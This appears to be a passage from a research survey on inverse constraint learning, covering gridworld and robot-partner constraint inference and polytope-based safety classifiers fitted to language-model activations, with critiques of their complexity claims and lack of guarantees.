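Most constraint learning in reinforcement learning gives up keeping the full set of consistent constraints in order to scale. Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood method adds forbidden cells one at a time, and a neural version by Malik and colleagues (2021) replaces the list of cells with a network that can evaluate any state. Some Bayesian and Gaussian-process methods, such as that of Qiu and colleagues, at least estimate the uncertainty in the constraints they learn.

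*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a formulation that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint. The second searches for the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. A policy that earns more reward than the expert plays the same role as an unsafe trajectory.

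The condition behind this search requires the policy to do no worse than the expert under every constraint in a family. If the family contained the true constraint and a solver met the condition exactly, the policy would be guaranteed to be at least as safe as the expert. If costs can be any linear function of the features, only policies that match the expert's feature counts exactly would pass, and those counts are the convex hull of a single demonstration. In practice, the method returns a trained neural classifier, whose output is extrapolation in places that neither the expert nor the learned policy visits.

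#### Greedy search with several kinds of expert

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends the maximum-likelihood approach to demonstrators with different, unknown preferences. Its method, MOCI, alternates between sorting the demonstrations into groups and estimating each group's reward. It then adds forbidden cells greedily, as Scobee and Sastry do, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

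The full cost is

O( I · K · |S| · |A| · H · (1 + R + C · M) ),

where I is the number of rounds, K the number of groups, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the length of a trajectory. R is the number of reward updates per round, C the number of constraints added and M the number of candidates tested for each. Shah and colleagues treat I, K, R, C and M as constants, which leaves O(|S| · |A| · H).

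That simplification leaves out part of the growth. The candidates are the unvisited cells, so a search that tests all of them has M close to |S|, and the computation grows with the square of the number of cells. Going from a 5×5 to a 10×10 grid, the simplified formula predicts an eightfold increase in running time. The measured time rose about fivefold for short trajectories, from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds, and nearly twelvefold for long ones, from 0.4 to 4.7 seconds.

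On a 5×5 grid, the mean squared error of MOCI's constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum likelihood and 0.36 for the neural method. Modeling two kinds of expert explains little of this gap, since MOCI's error was 0.0267 with a single group and 0.0233 with two. On average, about 13% of the cells MOCI prohibited were actually free. Shah and colleagues attribute these mistakes to cells that no expert had visited. A consistency test would have left many such cells undecided.

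#### Inferring a partner's limits

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that has to carry an object with a partner whose joints or movements have unknown limits. The robot first watches the partner work with another robot. It then scores each candidate limit from a fixed list by how well it explains both robots' actions, since the other robot often compensates for what the partner can't do. Computing the scores exactly is too slow in the harder settings, so neural networks trained on simulated examples estimate them.

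The table gives the inference error and how often the pair completed new tasks with obstacles. The inference error is the share of wrong entries in a yes-or-no description of the limits.

| | Rod in the plane | Two fixed arms | Two mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate limits | 2,665 | 172 | 475 |
| Error after 1 demonstration | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.190 |
| Error after 8 demonstrations | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
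| Success with inferred limits | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Success with the true limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Success without information from demonstrations | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |

Each success rate comes from 27 trials, so 63.0% and 70.4% correspond to 17 and 19 successes. Each description has 18 entries, and there were three test cases. The fixed arms' small error of 0.019 therefore means an average of one wrong entry across the three cases, which is enough to give one partner the wrong limits.

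The mobile arms have a 22-dimensional state, but the learner only chooses among 475 candidates, which combine 25 limits on the base with 19 on the arm. With so few candidates, computing the consistent set exactly would be easy. Ye and colleagues already do part of this in the two settings with arms, where they discard every candidate that is physically incompatible with the observed motion. A planner could keep all the remaining candidates and allow only motions that every one of them permits.

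This would be a certificate in their benchmark, because the true limit is always on the list. It would also be cautious, because the strictest compatible limit would stay on the list if a partner just never bent a joint very far. Ranking the remaining candidates by score reduces this caution. The planner uses several likely candidates for the rod and the fixed arms, but only the highest-scoring one for the mobile arms. Ye and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the robots' goals, their dynamics and how they choose actions.

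### Constraints in the activations of language models

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Llama2-7B has 4,096 per layer. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) adapt the idea behind CoCoRL to activations by looking for a polytope that contains those of safe text and excludes those of harmful text.

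The method uses gradient descent to fit a polytope with a fixed number of faces to text already labeled safe or unsafe. It fits the faces after a small trainable layer that is meant to separate different concepts. It doesn't compute a convex hull, because the computation needed to find the hull's faces grows like N^⌊d/2⌋ for N examples in d dimensions. Before the model writes each new word, the method checks the model's activations and, if they lie outside the polytope, moves them to a nearby point inside.

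As a classifier, the polytope was 91% accurate for Llama2-7B, 91% for Ministral-8B and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network with as many parameters reached 97%, 93% and 88%. But when used to steer the models, the polytope reduced the success rate of nine kinds of attack more than most other defenses did, without lowering the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Its faces also specialized in different kinds of harm, which makes them easier to interpret.

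In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) fit a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a longer list in which most entries are zero. With this step, two faces per polytope worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95 to 99%. With random starting directions on a smaller model, the best number of faces ranged from 5 to 25. On the version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction tuning, accuracy fell to 81% for one category. The tests used text similar to the training data, and they leave attacks for later work.

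Neither method keeps the full set of constraints consistent with its data. Each returns one polytope and treats any text inside it as safe, without guaranteeing that it is. CoCoRL's convexity argument doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how costs add up over a policy's steps. There is no proof that a point between two safe activations corresponds to safe text.

The main obstacle to an exact version is that a new text's activations would almost never lie in the hull of the safe examples. With 4,096 activations, the argument about points in a ball shows that N safe examples certify at most N/2^4,096 of the ball's volume. Computation is a smaller obstacle, because even at this size a linear program can test whether a point lies in the hull without finding any faces.

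Assuming a single flat boundary doesn't help much. With up to 4,096 labeled examples in general position, some halfspace fits the data whichever label a new text gets, so every new text is undecided. The autoencoder's list has 16,384 entries, so a constraint with only two faces still has 32,770 unknown numbers, and the faces can tilt in any direction.

With far more examples, probably no pair of faces would fit every label, because human labels contain mistakes and the categories have unclear boundaries. The consistent set would then be empty. The learner could ignore some labels, but it would lose the guarantee.
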